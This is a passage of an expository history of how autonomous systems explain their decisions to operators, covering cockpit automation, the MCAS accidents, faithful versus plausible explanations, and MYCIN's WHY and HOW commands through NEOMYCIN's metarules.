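# Explaining autonomous decisions to human operators: from the reflective AI of the 1980s to language-model agents

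## The problem of explaining a machine's decisions to its operator

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. Examples include autopilots, planetary rovers and software agents built on language models. The operator supervises the system, can intervene in it, and is responsible for what it does. To do this, the operator needs some explanation of the system's decisions, but the system makes them in terms the operator does not use, such as rule numbers, search scores, sensor values and the weights of a neural network.

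Research on explaining a machine's decisions began in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as rules. The best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes a burst of work in those years, then a lull, then a revival under the name "explainable AI" once it became clear that many AI applications were going unused, partly because people did not trust them. Miller objects that most of the newer work relies on researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. The people who understand a decision procedure best are poorly placed to judge what will help someone who does not understand it.

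### Advising and acting

MYCIN gave advice to physicians, who could read a recommendation and ask for its grounds before acting. The operator of such a system only has to decide whether to accept its conclusion. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in expert systems, set a fairly high standard for that decision, requiring that the user understand the conclusion well enough to take responsibility for acting on it or to refute it.

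Some systems leave the action to the operator, while others act on their own, and the operator learns of the decision afterwards or not at all. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report (Billings, 1991), describes both kinds in airliners of the time. Ground proximity warning systems warned the crew and left the manoeuvre to them. The McDonnell-Douglas MD-11, then entering service, automatically reconfigured its subsystems after certain hardware failures.

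What the operator of an acting system needs to know is best documented in aviation. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, an early airliner with a heavily computerised cockpit. As Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported, the pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about what automation did to workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. The field remembers the work for the questions pilots put to the automation. A set of NASA slides, *Human Factors of Automation In The Airline Cockpit*, lists three:

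- What is it doing now?
- Why did it do that?
- What will it do next?

A pilot asks three questions about an automated system to learn what state it is in, whether to let it carry on, and how long there is to step in. Some versions of this list add a fourth question, "How did I get here?"

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when a pilot cannot answer "what is it doing now?" or "what will it do next?" *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, examines the electric motor that trims the aircraft's nose up or down. Both the autopilot and a program called MCAS could command it. Pulling back on the control column stopped the motor if the autopilot was driving the nose down, but did not stop it if MCAS was, because the design disabled the cut-off switch whenever MCAS was active. An engineer with the diagram could predict every movement, but a pilot who could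 not tell which program was in control could not predict any of them. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction just beforehand, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. In most cases, the crews they studied noticed the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, such as when it flew through an altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time left to recover.

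### Why a complete record does not help

A complete log may not explain a machine's decisions to its operator, because it can be too long to read. Suppose a system makes 10 decisions a second, weighs 50 alternatives for each, and logs 10 words about each alternative. In one hour it would make 36,000 decisions, weigh 1.8 million alternatives, and log 18 million words. At 250 words a minute, the operator would need 1,200 hours to read that log, or thirty 40-hour working weeks.

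The assumed decision rate is reasonable. In an interview for Intel, the aerospace engineer Mykel Kochenderfer gave typical rates of one decision a second for aircraft collision avoidance and one every 10 milliseconds for autonomous cars. With the other assumptions unchanged, the reading time falls to 120 hours at the first rate and rises to 12,000 hours at the second.

People also miss important information in much smaller records. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, recounts how a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached the limit of what it could correct. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. The autopilot worked by turning the same control wheel the pilots used, so the crew could have seen from the wheel's position how hard it was correcting.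 Norman asks the reader to imagine a human first officer flying by hand instead. That officer would probably have remarked, well before the limit, on having to correct more and more, and such a remark would have been more useful to the crew than the wheel's continuous display.

Adding alarms does not give operators the explanation they need. Norman describes cockpits in which each instrument had its own threshold and its own buzzer, and calls this a good example of how not to inform people. The pilots Woods and Sarter interviewed wanted the automation to "stop interrupting me while I am busy." Operators need more information as trouble grows, so an explanation that takes effort to absorb demands the most attention when they have the least to spare.

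The log is still useful. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) want an agent to store the options it considered, its reasons for choosing among them, and the events that forced it to change plans. Their example is a military robot that is debriefed by its human supervisor after a mission. They think explaining a long stretch of activity this way is far harder than explaining single choices as they arise, as a product recommender might. In their design, the agent uses the record to give the supervisor a summary and answer particular questions, rather than handing over the record itself.

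### Trace, strategy, justification and contrast

Southwick uses the example of a program that diagnoses car faults to illustrate the main things such an answer could contain. The program has identified a clogged fuel filter as the reason the engine stopped.

A *trace* is the record of the steps the program took to reach its decision. Here it would run: the driver reported that the engine spluttered, and a rule in the program links spluttering to the filter. A *strategic explanation* gives the plan behind the order of the steps: there were three engine subsystems to check, and the program took the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. A *justification* gives the reason in the subject matter why a step is sound. A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, and an engine without petrol stops. (Southwick's own term for this is a "deep" explanation.)

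The program can print the trace from the data it already has. The other two need knowledge that a plain set of rules leaves out. A rule linking spluttering to the filter works just as well if the program has no representation of petrol, and the author of the rules may have chosen the order of the checks without recording why.

The right explanation also depends on what the listener asked. A *contrastive explanation* answers "why this rather than that?", and Miller concludes from a survey of the philosophical and psychological literature that people's why-questions nearly always have this form, even when they leave the second half unspoken. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. That explanation is enough for someone who wondered why he drank at all, but someone who expected him to drink tea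 needs to know that he hates tea.

Explaining a decision takes much less work when the operator asks why the system chose it over a specific alternative. *Explainable AI* (2017) takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton the point that the explainer need only understand the difference between the two cases, and can give a complete answer without knowing every cause of the event. In the 18-million-word log, a question about one decision and one rejected alternative concerns two entries, about 20 words in total. But the system has to find out which alternative the operator has in mind. If it guesses wrong, its answer will be true but useless, like saying "I was thirsty" when asked why you chose tea over another drink.

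### Three difficulties

Anyone who builds a system to give such accounts runs into three problems, and solving one of them does not solve the others.

The first is choosing the *level of abstraction*, which can range from single program steps to goals and reasons. "Set the left motor to 0.4" and "went round the crate" can describe the same second of a robot's operation. No level is right for everyone. Southwick notes that simple traces gave every user the same answer, although a novice and the system's designer want different things. Langley and colleagues would organise reports as a hierarchy, so that the listener starts with an abstract account and asks for more detail where needed. That helps once the operator knows which part to ask about. Someone or some program must still choose which few of the 36,000 decisions to mention, and the system's own confidence is a poor guide. The Future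 of Life Institute's *Explainable AI a discussion with Dan Weld* (2017) gives the example of an image classifier that is shown a white dog for the first time and may classify it, with high confidence, as not a dog. A filter that reported only uncertain decisions would miss this error.

The second difficulty is finding a human concept for a machine's internal quantity. Rules written by a person come with human concepts, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes an engineer who says developers learn little about why a given result came out by inspecting these weights. The overview adds that a network of probabilities, usually thought easier to read, loses that advantage when it has hundreds of nodes that match no human idea. Reporting the number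 itself is a weak substitute, since Miller found that people get more from a cause than from a probability. Langley and colleagues ask for explanations in terms of beliefs, goals and activities, but do not require the machine to use those terms internally. This is sensible, but when the machine computes in other terms, its computation has to be translated into the explanation, and the translation can be wrong.

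The third difficulty is making the explanation faithful. A *faithful explanation* names what caused the decision. A *plausible explanation* convinces the listener, whether or not it is faithful. Southwick points out that the order in which a programmer writes rules affects what a rule-based system does. The car program, for example, might check the fuel system first only because the fuel rules come first in the file. If it told the driver that the symptoms pointed to the fuel system, the explanation would be plausible and mechanically sound, but it would not be the reason the program started there. This driver would lose nothing, but the next driver, whose symptoms point to the ignition, would see the program start with the fuel system again and not know why.

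A brief explanation can still be faithful. According to Miller, people seldom expect the whole cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes out of very many. An explanation that does the same is faithful as long as the causes it names really did bring about the event. But listeners cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful from how it sounds. Southwick warned that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. In MIRI's *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, Atkinson, a researcher on human trust in machines, judged that too much trust is a bigger danger than too little in many applications. If he is right, this problem matters more, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation encourages too much trust. The chain of thought, the text a language model writes as it works towards an answer, may also be convincing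 but unfaithful.

The difference between plausible and faithful explanations also affects how to test them. Langley and colleagues suggest asking people how clear and suitable they find the agent's answers, and checking whether they can afterward predict what it will do in new situations. Clarity ratings measure how plausible an explanation is. The prediction test comes closer to measuring what an operator needs, though people can predict well enough from an unfaithful explanation until conditions change.

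### Reflection, and the question of scale

In the 1980s, one line of research seemed to offer a way to avoid the problem of faithfulness. A program was "reflective" if it had a representation of itself that it could reason about and act on. In the strict version, the representation and the program's actual behaviour always changed together. An explanation read off such a self-description could hardly be out of date or invented, and whoever wrote the self-description could use terms a person understood. Atkinson, speaking some three decades later, still thought that a deep solution to the opacity of intelligent systems would require machines to be more self-aware, and to reason more about their own reasoning, than engineers could then make them.

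Even a perfectly accurate self-description must be short enough for an operator to use. MIRI's overview notes that a logical system with 200 rules may be easier to inspect than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but raises the question of whether this still holds with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. At 20 words a rule, 100,000 rules come to 2 million words, which would take about 133 hours to read, and the reader would still have to work out how the rules combine.

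Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at Liverpool who works on mathematical proofs about autonomous systems, argues in MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014) that high-level rules stay relatively transparent as they multiply, but the methods for proving things about them scale badly. He proposes putting the important choices into a small component with explicit reasons for what it selects, and leaving planning and control to separate modules underneath. Fisher hoped that a suitable logical language could reduce 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100, few enough to read in eight minutes if each is 20 words long.

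That was a hope about design, not a measurement. The small component selects among options that other modules supply, so its reasons are only as good as what it receives. The basic behaviour of MCAS, for example, is easy to explain. It trims the nose down when the flaps are up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) reads too high. On Lion Air 610, the left sensor was sending a false angle. A faithful report of the rule would have told the pilots what MCAS was doing and why, but they would still have needed to find out that the reading was wrong.

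## MYCIN and TEIRESIAS: reading the chain of rules back to the user

A physician often has to treat a bacterial infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. A specimen may show growth within 12 hours, but a firm identification takes 24 to 48 hours or longer. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise physicians in this situation. It asked the physician questions, listed the organisms the treatment should cover, and recommended antibiotics and doses.

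MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical one: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test) and rod-shaped, and grows only without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it worked backwards from what it had to find out. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal with its own list of rules. If those rules could not supply the fact, MYCIN asked the physician, and if the physician did not know either, it skipped the rule that needed the fact. So nearly every question MYCIN asked came from a rule it was trying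 to apply, and it tried each rule in order to reach a particular goal.

The 0.6 in the *Bacteroides* rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It is the certainty of the conclusion when all the conditions are definitely true. Otherwise, MYCIN multiplied it by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the dye test and the shape are certain but the oxygen result has a certainty of 0.8, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

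When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths x and y, the combined certainty is x + y(1 − x), so new evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which the physician guessed *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three supporting rules raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74. The first of these rules must have contributed about 0.24, since 0.3 + 0.24 × 0.7 is roughly 0.47. These numbers are not probabilities, since the same consultation gave *Bacteroides* 0.7 as the identity of the same organism, and 0.74 and 0.7 add up to 1.44.

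### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to the team's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, who designed the original system, added a command called RULE. When a user typed it in reply to one of MYCIN's questions, the program printed the current rule in Lisp, the system's programming language. At weekly research meetings, the group agreed that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the question.

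MYCIN's developers attached English phrases to the medical attributes and functions in the rules, leaving blanks for the details. This was manageable because all the rules were built from about 60 basic components. When the group published its first journal article in 1973, MYCIN could explain itself only by showing one translated rule at a time.

The group changed its plans in response to an essay published that year by Gorry, who worked at MIT on a program for diagnosing kidney failure. The MIT program made good decisions by statistical methods, but Gorry argued that experts could improve such a program directly only if it identified the steps and facts behind its deductions in terms a physician could understand. RULE did not meet that standard. Randall Davis, who had since joined the project, turned RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to follow the reasoning up to the topmost goal,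 and added HOW to follow it down. This work grew into TEIRESIAS, Davis's thesis program, which ran alongside MYCIN and let a medical expert inspect and correct its rules.

### The history tree and question 15

WHY and HOW depended on the history tree, a record MYCIN built during the consultation. Each node represented a goal and held the question MYCIN had asked about it or the rules it had tried. The tree also recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. When checking a rule created a new goal, the node for that goal went under the rule.

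The dialogue that Scott and colleagues published starts at question 15, which asks whether the patient's infection with "ORGANISM-1" is hospital-acquired. The relevant branch of the tree looked like this:

- Goal: the identity of ORGANISM-1, which MYCIN pursued with Rule 003
  - Goal: the category of ORGANISM-1, which MYCIN pursued with Rule 037
    - Goal: whether the infection is hospital-acquired, which MYCIN pursued by asking question 15

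The physician types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN first restates this as a full question about why it is important to know where the patient caught the infection. It then goes up one level in the tree and prints the goal there, which is to determine the organism's category, and Rule 037, which links that goal to the question.

MYCIN divides the rule's conditions into those already settled and those still open. The settled conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. The open condition is whether the patient caught the infection outside hospital. If so, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. Rule 037 also gives weak evidence, at 0.1, for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. MYCIN prints this conclusion last because it has no bearing on the organism's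 category.

Asking WHY a second time moves the explanation up another level. MYCIN needs the category to identify the organism using Rule 003, which compares the organism with known members of its category and, where they match, proposes them as the identity with a strength of 0.9. The English translation of the rule's condition is barely readable. It requires that the organism and the category members "agree with respect to the following properties: air conformation."

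The HOW command goes back down the chain of rules. MYCIN has numbered every line it printed, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask where the claim about facultative growth came from. MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave a certainty of 0.8 to facultative growth and 0.2 to growth only without oxygen. If the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the dye test, MYCIN replies "You said so" and cites question 11. A physician who had typed the wrong result there could then find the mistake.

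### Why the answers were faithful, and where they fell short

These answers name what caused the question because MYCIN translated the same rules it ran. Each rule was a piece of Lisp code. The rule interpreter (the part of MYCIN that applied the rules) executed that code to draw a conclusion, and the explanation program built its English sentence from it. In *Explanation* (1980), Davis describes altering the interpreter to record each attempt to use a rule, so nobody had to work out afterwards what the program had probably done.

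MYCIN also didn't need anyone to keep a separate description up to date. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives another version of Rule 037, from the mid-1970s, with no condition about hospitals. WHY would have printed whichever version MYCIN was running.

Davis ranked accuracy above comprehensibility in the design. He admitted to a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive, but resisted it because an inaccurate explanation is useless for finding errors. To demonstrate how explanations could help find errors, Davis deleted a rule and ran a case in which MYCIN wrongly gave *Pseudomonas* as a possible cause. An expert typed HOW and learned that this conclusion rested partly on MYCIN's failure to determine the organism's category. Two more HOWs showed that one rule that might have supplied the category applied only to infections caught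 in hospital, and the other only to meningitis in very young infants. The patient was a 34-year-old man who had caught the infection outside hospital. The expert then began to enter a new rule.

The wording of an answer could still mislead. MYCIN treated an ordinary condition as true if its certainty was above 0.2, but the English translation called such a fact "established". In Davis's version of the hospital dialogue, WHY lists facultative growth as established, and only HOW shows that the evidence was 0.8 for it and 0.2 against, or 0.6 overall. The 0.8 printed with Rule 037 could also mislead, because it holds only if all the rule's conditions are certain. In the dialogue from Scott and colleagues, the oxygen result has a certainty of 0.8, so learning that the patient caught the infection outside hospital would add support of only 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8).

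Some of MYCIN's behaviour came not from the chain of rules but from how rule writers had arranged the conditions within certain rules, so that the program would look into particular facts first. Nothing in the system marked these rules. When the user asked WHY, MYCIN gave a true reason for needing the answer, but not the reason for asking at that moment. The same gap appears in the car-repair program that checks the fuel system first because of where its rules sit in the file.

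MYCIN also asked for certain standard facts, such as the site of a culture, as soon as the culture came up. No rule prompted these questions, so Davis wrote a special reply for them. The reply correctly stated that the site was a standard item, then added that it was "very important" for identifying an organism and "significant" for detecting contamination. TEIRESIAS chose these words by counting the rules that used the site. The count is a fair guide to how MYCIN might use the answer later, but it played no part in the decision to ask.

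Davis considered drug selection the most serious omission. Part of the process was in rules, but complex Lisp code handled much of the search for a few drugs that would cover the likely organisms with few side effects. WHY and HOW could not explain that code, so a physician could find out why MYCIN suspected *E. coli* much more easily than why it preferred one combination of drugs to another, which was the advice the physician had to act on. William Clancey, another member of the group, later worked on moving the selection procedure into a form the explanation program could use.

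### How far one WHY should climb

A faithful chain of rules can include steps that users don't need. For example, one MYCIN rule concludes that a gram-positive, rod-shaped organism belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. Davis wanted users to be able to skip such steps, which required a measure of how informative each rule was.

The measure was −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule with a CF of 1 scores zero, and the score rises as certainty falls. TEIRESIAS added up the scores of the rules between the current question and the top of the tree, then rescaled the total to 10. A user could type WHY 4 to climb four-tenths of the way up in one answer.

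Davis's example is a chain of three rules, with certainty factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, that leads from the number of organisms in a culture to the organisms that treatment should cover. In base-10 logarithms (the base makes no difference after rescaling), the scores are 0.046, 0 and 0.046, which total 0.092. Davis puts this at roughly two-fifths of the way to the top, so the whole distance must be about 0.23. WHY 4 therefore compresses all three rules into the single statement that MYCIN needs the number of organisms to decide what treatment should cover. The statement is true but omits every reason that connects the two. A user who found it too brief could type EXPLAIN to get the missing steps.

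The measure works less well on a different chain, from van Melle's chapter. There MYCIN asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. If the last goal in this chain is taken as the top of the tree, the distances are:

| Rule | What the rule links | CF | −log(CF) | Distance out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 039 | Penicillinase in the culture, to whether the organism is a contaminant | 0.4 | 0.398 | 9.0 |
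| 032 | Not being a contaminant, to significant disease | 0.9 | 0.046 | 1.0 |
| 090 | Significant disease, to needing treatment | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

WHY 4 covered three rules in Davis's example but does not cover even one here. Rule 039 takes up nine-tenths of the distance only because its evidence is weak.

The opposite error, scoring an informative rule as uninformative, is more troubling. The middle rule in Davis's chain scores zero, as if it were a definition, because its certainty factor is 1. The rule concludes that the site of the culture is a site of infection if the specimen is less than seven days old and the disease is significant, and a physician might well want to know about the seven-day limit. Shortliffe prints another rule with a certainty factor of 1, which excludes five antibiotics when the patient has meningitis. That rule also scores zero, because the measure does not distinguish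 rules that are certain from rules that are obvious.

Davis knew that the measure was crude. It ignored what the user already knew and had no formal basis, since certainty factors are not probabilities. He defended it as a setting that users could adjust. Wallis and Shortliffe later reported in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that users seldom did. A user had to choose the number before seeing the reasoning it would condense. Wallis and Shortliffe thought it would be better for the system to determine when a summary was appropriate.

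### Matching the detail to the listener

Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that made part of this choice for the user. Whoever entered the medical knowledge rated each concept for complexity and importance. The user typed a level of expertise from 1 to 10, and the program mentioned a concept if its complexity lay between that level and two points above it. If the user asked for more detail, the program raised the upper limit by another two points. It also included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's level, and it always kept both ends of the chain.

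Their example explains how hyperparathyroidism, an overactive parathyroid gland, causes kidney stones:

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevated cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | No | No | No |
| Increased activity of osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
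| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hypercalcaemia (too much calcium in the blood) | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increased calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A user at level 3 learns that the overactive gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes stones. For a user at level 6, hypercalcaemia is too simple to include based on its complexity alone, but the explanation keeps it because its importance is 8.

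This is a better basis than certainty for omitting concepts, because it separates difficulty from importance. But the cut-offs have odd results at the top of the scale. At level 9, the complexity range starts at 9, and a concept outside that range would need an importance of 11 to be included. Under the published rules, a near-expert would read that elevated cyclic AMP causes kidney stones, with no mention of calcium. Wallis and Shortliffe regarded hand-assigned ratings as a limitation and wanted later programs to calculate them. They illustrated the method with sample dialogues rather than a trial with physicians.

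Wallis and Shortliffe's treatment of uncertain evidence also shows how a helpful explanation can differ from the computation. One rule infers from bilirubin, a breakdown product of blood, in the fluid around a fetus that the fetus's red blood cells are being destroyed. To explain the rule, the program describes the mechanism in the other direction, from blood destruction to bilirubin. It then says the inference is uncertain because bilirubin can have other sources, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury. This explanation is medically sound and probably what a student needs. However, Wallis and Shortliffe recommended taking the strength of such a rule directly from an expert's judgement, because the statistics for calculating it were rarely available. If the builder did that, the listed alternatives would justify the uncertainty, but the rule's strength would not have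 been calculated from them.

### Questions MYCIN could not answer well

In seminars held in 1979 and 1980, the Stanford group went through examples of MYCIN's poor answers. Some failed because the rules did not contain the medical reasons behind them, a gap that later programs were meant to fill. Others failed because MYCIN misinterpreted the user's question. The group found simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew, what information about the patient was available, and what the dialogue had already covered.

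WHY was ambiguous. MYCIN always interpreted it as "why is this fact important?", but Davis pointed out that a user might equally mean "why did you ask about that instead of something else?" or "why did you ask about it now?" TEIRESIAS could not answer either of these contrastive questions. Restating the question before answering it at least showed the user which meaning MYCIN was answering.

MYCIN did better when the user named the alternative in a typed question. When asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*, it found Rule 033, the only rule that could have concluded the organism was *Streptococcus*. MYCIN had never tried that rule because it required a round organism, and this one was a rod. The question-answering program did little analysis of English. It matched each question against about 50 patterns, using a dictionary of roughly 1,400 words.

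MYCIN also kept no useful memory of the conversation. Each question had to be complete in itself, so a physician who had just been discussing ORGANISM-1 had to name it again in the next one. According to the team's history, MYCIN had no sense of dialogue, but Wallis and Shortliffe credit it with a limited one because it could adjust some answers to the topic.

A deeper limitation was that MYCIN could read its rules but not the rule interpreter, the code that decided when to try them. Scott and colleagues did not attempt to give it that ability. They wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built the necessary facts about the interpreter into it. The guarantee of accuracy therefore covered the content of the rules, but not the procedure for using them. Davis acknowledged that almost any change to that procedure required programmers to rewrite the explanation routines. If they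 forgot, the explanations could become wrong without any visible sign.

Printing the interpreter's own code would not have solved this, because the code does not record the programmer's purpose. Davis gives the example of CAR, a Lisp operation that returns the first item in a list. Inside a loop, the programmer may be using it to get the next item, but the code is the same. Davis suggested that programmers write down their intentions alongside the code so that an explanation program could use them. Clancey's analysis of what the rules left out led to a program that put the diagnostic strategy into separate rules.

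### What physicians wanted

The group's best evidence on users is a survey of physicians that Teach and Shortliffe reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. The team's history gives the sample as 200 physicians, but the published analysis covers 146. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). The ability to explain diagnoses and treatment decisions came first, at 1.42, and availability at any time and place came second, at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in treatment scored −0.25.

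The physicians rated a demand for perfection and weren't choosing between a reliable program and one that explains itself, so their ratings don't show that they preferred explanation to accuracy. They may have held the program to the same standard as a human colleague.

The sample was also favourable, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians who received the questionnaire. Still, the two groups did not differ in what they required of a program, though they differed in how they expected computers to affect medicine.

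The survey shows that these physicians wanted explanations, but not whether MYCIN's explanations would have improved their decisions. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so researchers had little chance to find out. The experts and programmers who maintained the rules had the clearest use for the trace.

WHY and HOW still spread well beyond medicine. The group removed the medical rules from MYCIN and turned the remainder into EMYCIN, a "shell" that others could fill with rules on another subject. The explanation commands carried over almost unchanged because they depended only on the form of the rules. Commercial expert-system shells copied the trace, which took little work to include because a customer who had written the rules had already written most of the explanation.

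## NEOMYCIN: writing the strategy down so it can be explained

In the late 1970s William Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules (Clancey, 1979). A student worked through a case that MYCIN could solve, and GUIDON compared the student's diagnoses with MYCIN's conclusions. GUIDON kept its knowledge of how to run a lesson separate from the medical rules, so it could also teach from other sets of rules written in the same form.

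The medical rules were the weak part. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes the exchange that showed this. A student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, because the patient was 34. GUIDON replied that this age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. MYCIN did have a rule linking ages 15 to 55 to that organism, but it had not yet settled the rule's other conditions. It had therefore concluded nothing, and GUIDON rejected a reasonable answer.

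In that rule, age is the evidence, but in other rules an age condition only stops MYCIN from asking a silly question. The rules contained nothing that GUIDON could use to tell the two cases apart.

### The alcoholic rule, clause by clause

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, went back through MYCIN's rules to work out what each condition was for. Rule 535, the "alcoholic rule", has five:

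| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. The infection that needs treatment is meningitis | Sets the context, and makes MYCIN settle this first |
| 2. Only circumstantial evidence is available | Sets the context: the laboratory has not identified the organism |
| 3. The meningitis is bacterial | Sets the context, and makes MYCIN settle this after condition 1 |
| 4. The patient is over 17 | Stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
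| 5. The patient is an alcoholic | Supplies the medical evidence |

If all five hold, there is evidence of strength 0.3 for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* and 0.2 for *E. coli*.

The order of the rule's conditions doesn't affect its logical meaning. But MYCIN checked them from first to last and tried to obtain any missing fact as it went. If conditions 4 and 5 were swapped, it would reach the same conclusions but ask about drinking habits even when the patient was four years old. If conditions 1 and 3 were swapped, it would try to determine the type of meningitis before checking whether the patient had meningitis.

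Condition 4 rests on an assumption about how people behave, not on medical knowledge. The assumption has exceptions, such as a 16-year-old with a drinking problem, who can never satisfy the rule. Clancey thought that this kind of link should probably carry its own certainty factor.

Suppose a student types WHY when MYCIN asks about alcoholism. MYCIN would correctly list the first four conditions as established, give the fifth as still open, and print the conclusion. But it would list the age condition beside the meningitis condition as if the two served the same purpose. The student would also not learn why MYCIN had looked for meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial. MYCIN was following a sound strategy of starting with broad categories of disease and refining them, but the rule authors had expressed that strategy only through the order of the conditions.

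In one consultation, MYCIN asked about alcoholism in question 34 and about removal of the spleen in question 38. Both are relevant to *Diplococcus*, but in between MYCIN asked about hospital infection, an inflamed throat and ear infection. The order reflected no strategy, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. A faithful answer to "why ask that now?" would therefore have cited the rule's number.

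The student would not learn why alcoholism points to *Diplococcus* either. Clancey wrote a small program to supply such reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It removed the conditions that set the context or screened out questions, which left just one condition in the vast majority of rules, and then described that condition as a step in the course of an infection. Alcoholism, for example, lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs, and it weakens the patient's defences.

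Clancey called this kind of reason "support" and showed its value with another rule that forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and discolours the teeth. A physician who knows this can decide to break the rule when the infection might kill the child.

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the trouble extended beyond teaching: people who had not written MYCIN's rules also found them hard to modify. When the Stanford group set out to reorganise the rules, they needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what they did.

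### Tasks and metarules

The reorganised program, NEOMYCIN, concentrated on strategy and left out most of the support. This was partly because causal explanations are what Clancey called a "bottomless pit", in which each step leads to a question about the one beneath it.

Davis had already proposed metarules, or rules about how to use other rules. One metarule, for pelvic abscesses, was to try rules that mention one family of bacteria before rules that mention another. The underlying principle is to consider common causes first, but the metarule contained only the result of applying that principle to one disease. A student could follow it without learning how to approach any other infection.

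NEOMYCIN's metarules contain no medical terms. Their wording was strongly influenced by Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known as a good teacher, whose interviews and classes Clancey and a colleague recorded. Beckett told students to ask a couple of general questions before "zeroing in", and to consider serious causes as well as common ones. This advice about how to search for a diagnosis would apply to almost any disease.

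A *task* in NEOMYCIN is something the program is trying to do, such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new symptom. A *metarule* is one method for doing a task. Its condition says when the method applies, and its action starts another task, asks a question or applies a medical rule. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) report a total of 30 tasks and 74 metarules in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*.

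One metarule for pursuing a hypothesis is to pursue its unusual causes, if any are on record. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up "unusual causes" in its medical knowledge and finds the bacterium *Listeria*, among others. It adds these to the list of possibilities and investigates each in turn.

This works only if someone has labelled the medical facts in terms the metarules can use. NEOMYCIN therefore records which causes are common, which symptoms are subtypes of others, which findings demand an explanation and when a question is not worth asking. By 1986 the metarules used about 170 such relations, which made explicit much of what MYCIN had left implicit in the order of conditions.

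### Two answers to WHY

Hasling and colleagues print a MYCIN consultation in which question 42 asks whether a patient called Mary lives in a crowded environment. When the user types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine which organisms might be causing the infection. It has already established that the infection is meningitis, that no organisms were visible in a stained sample of spinal fluid, and that the infection is bacterial. If Mary does live in a crowded environment, that is weak evidence (0.2) for *Neisseria meningitidis*.

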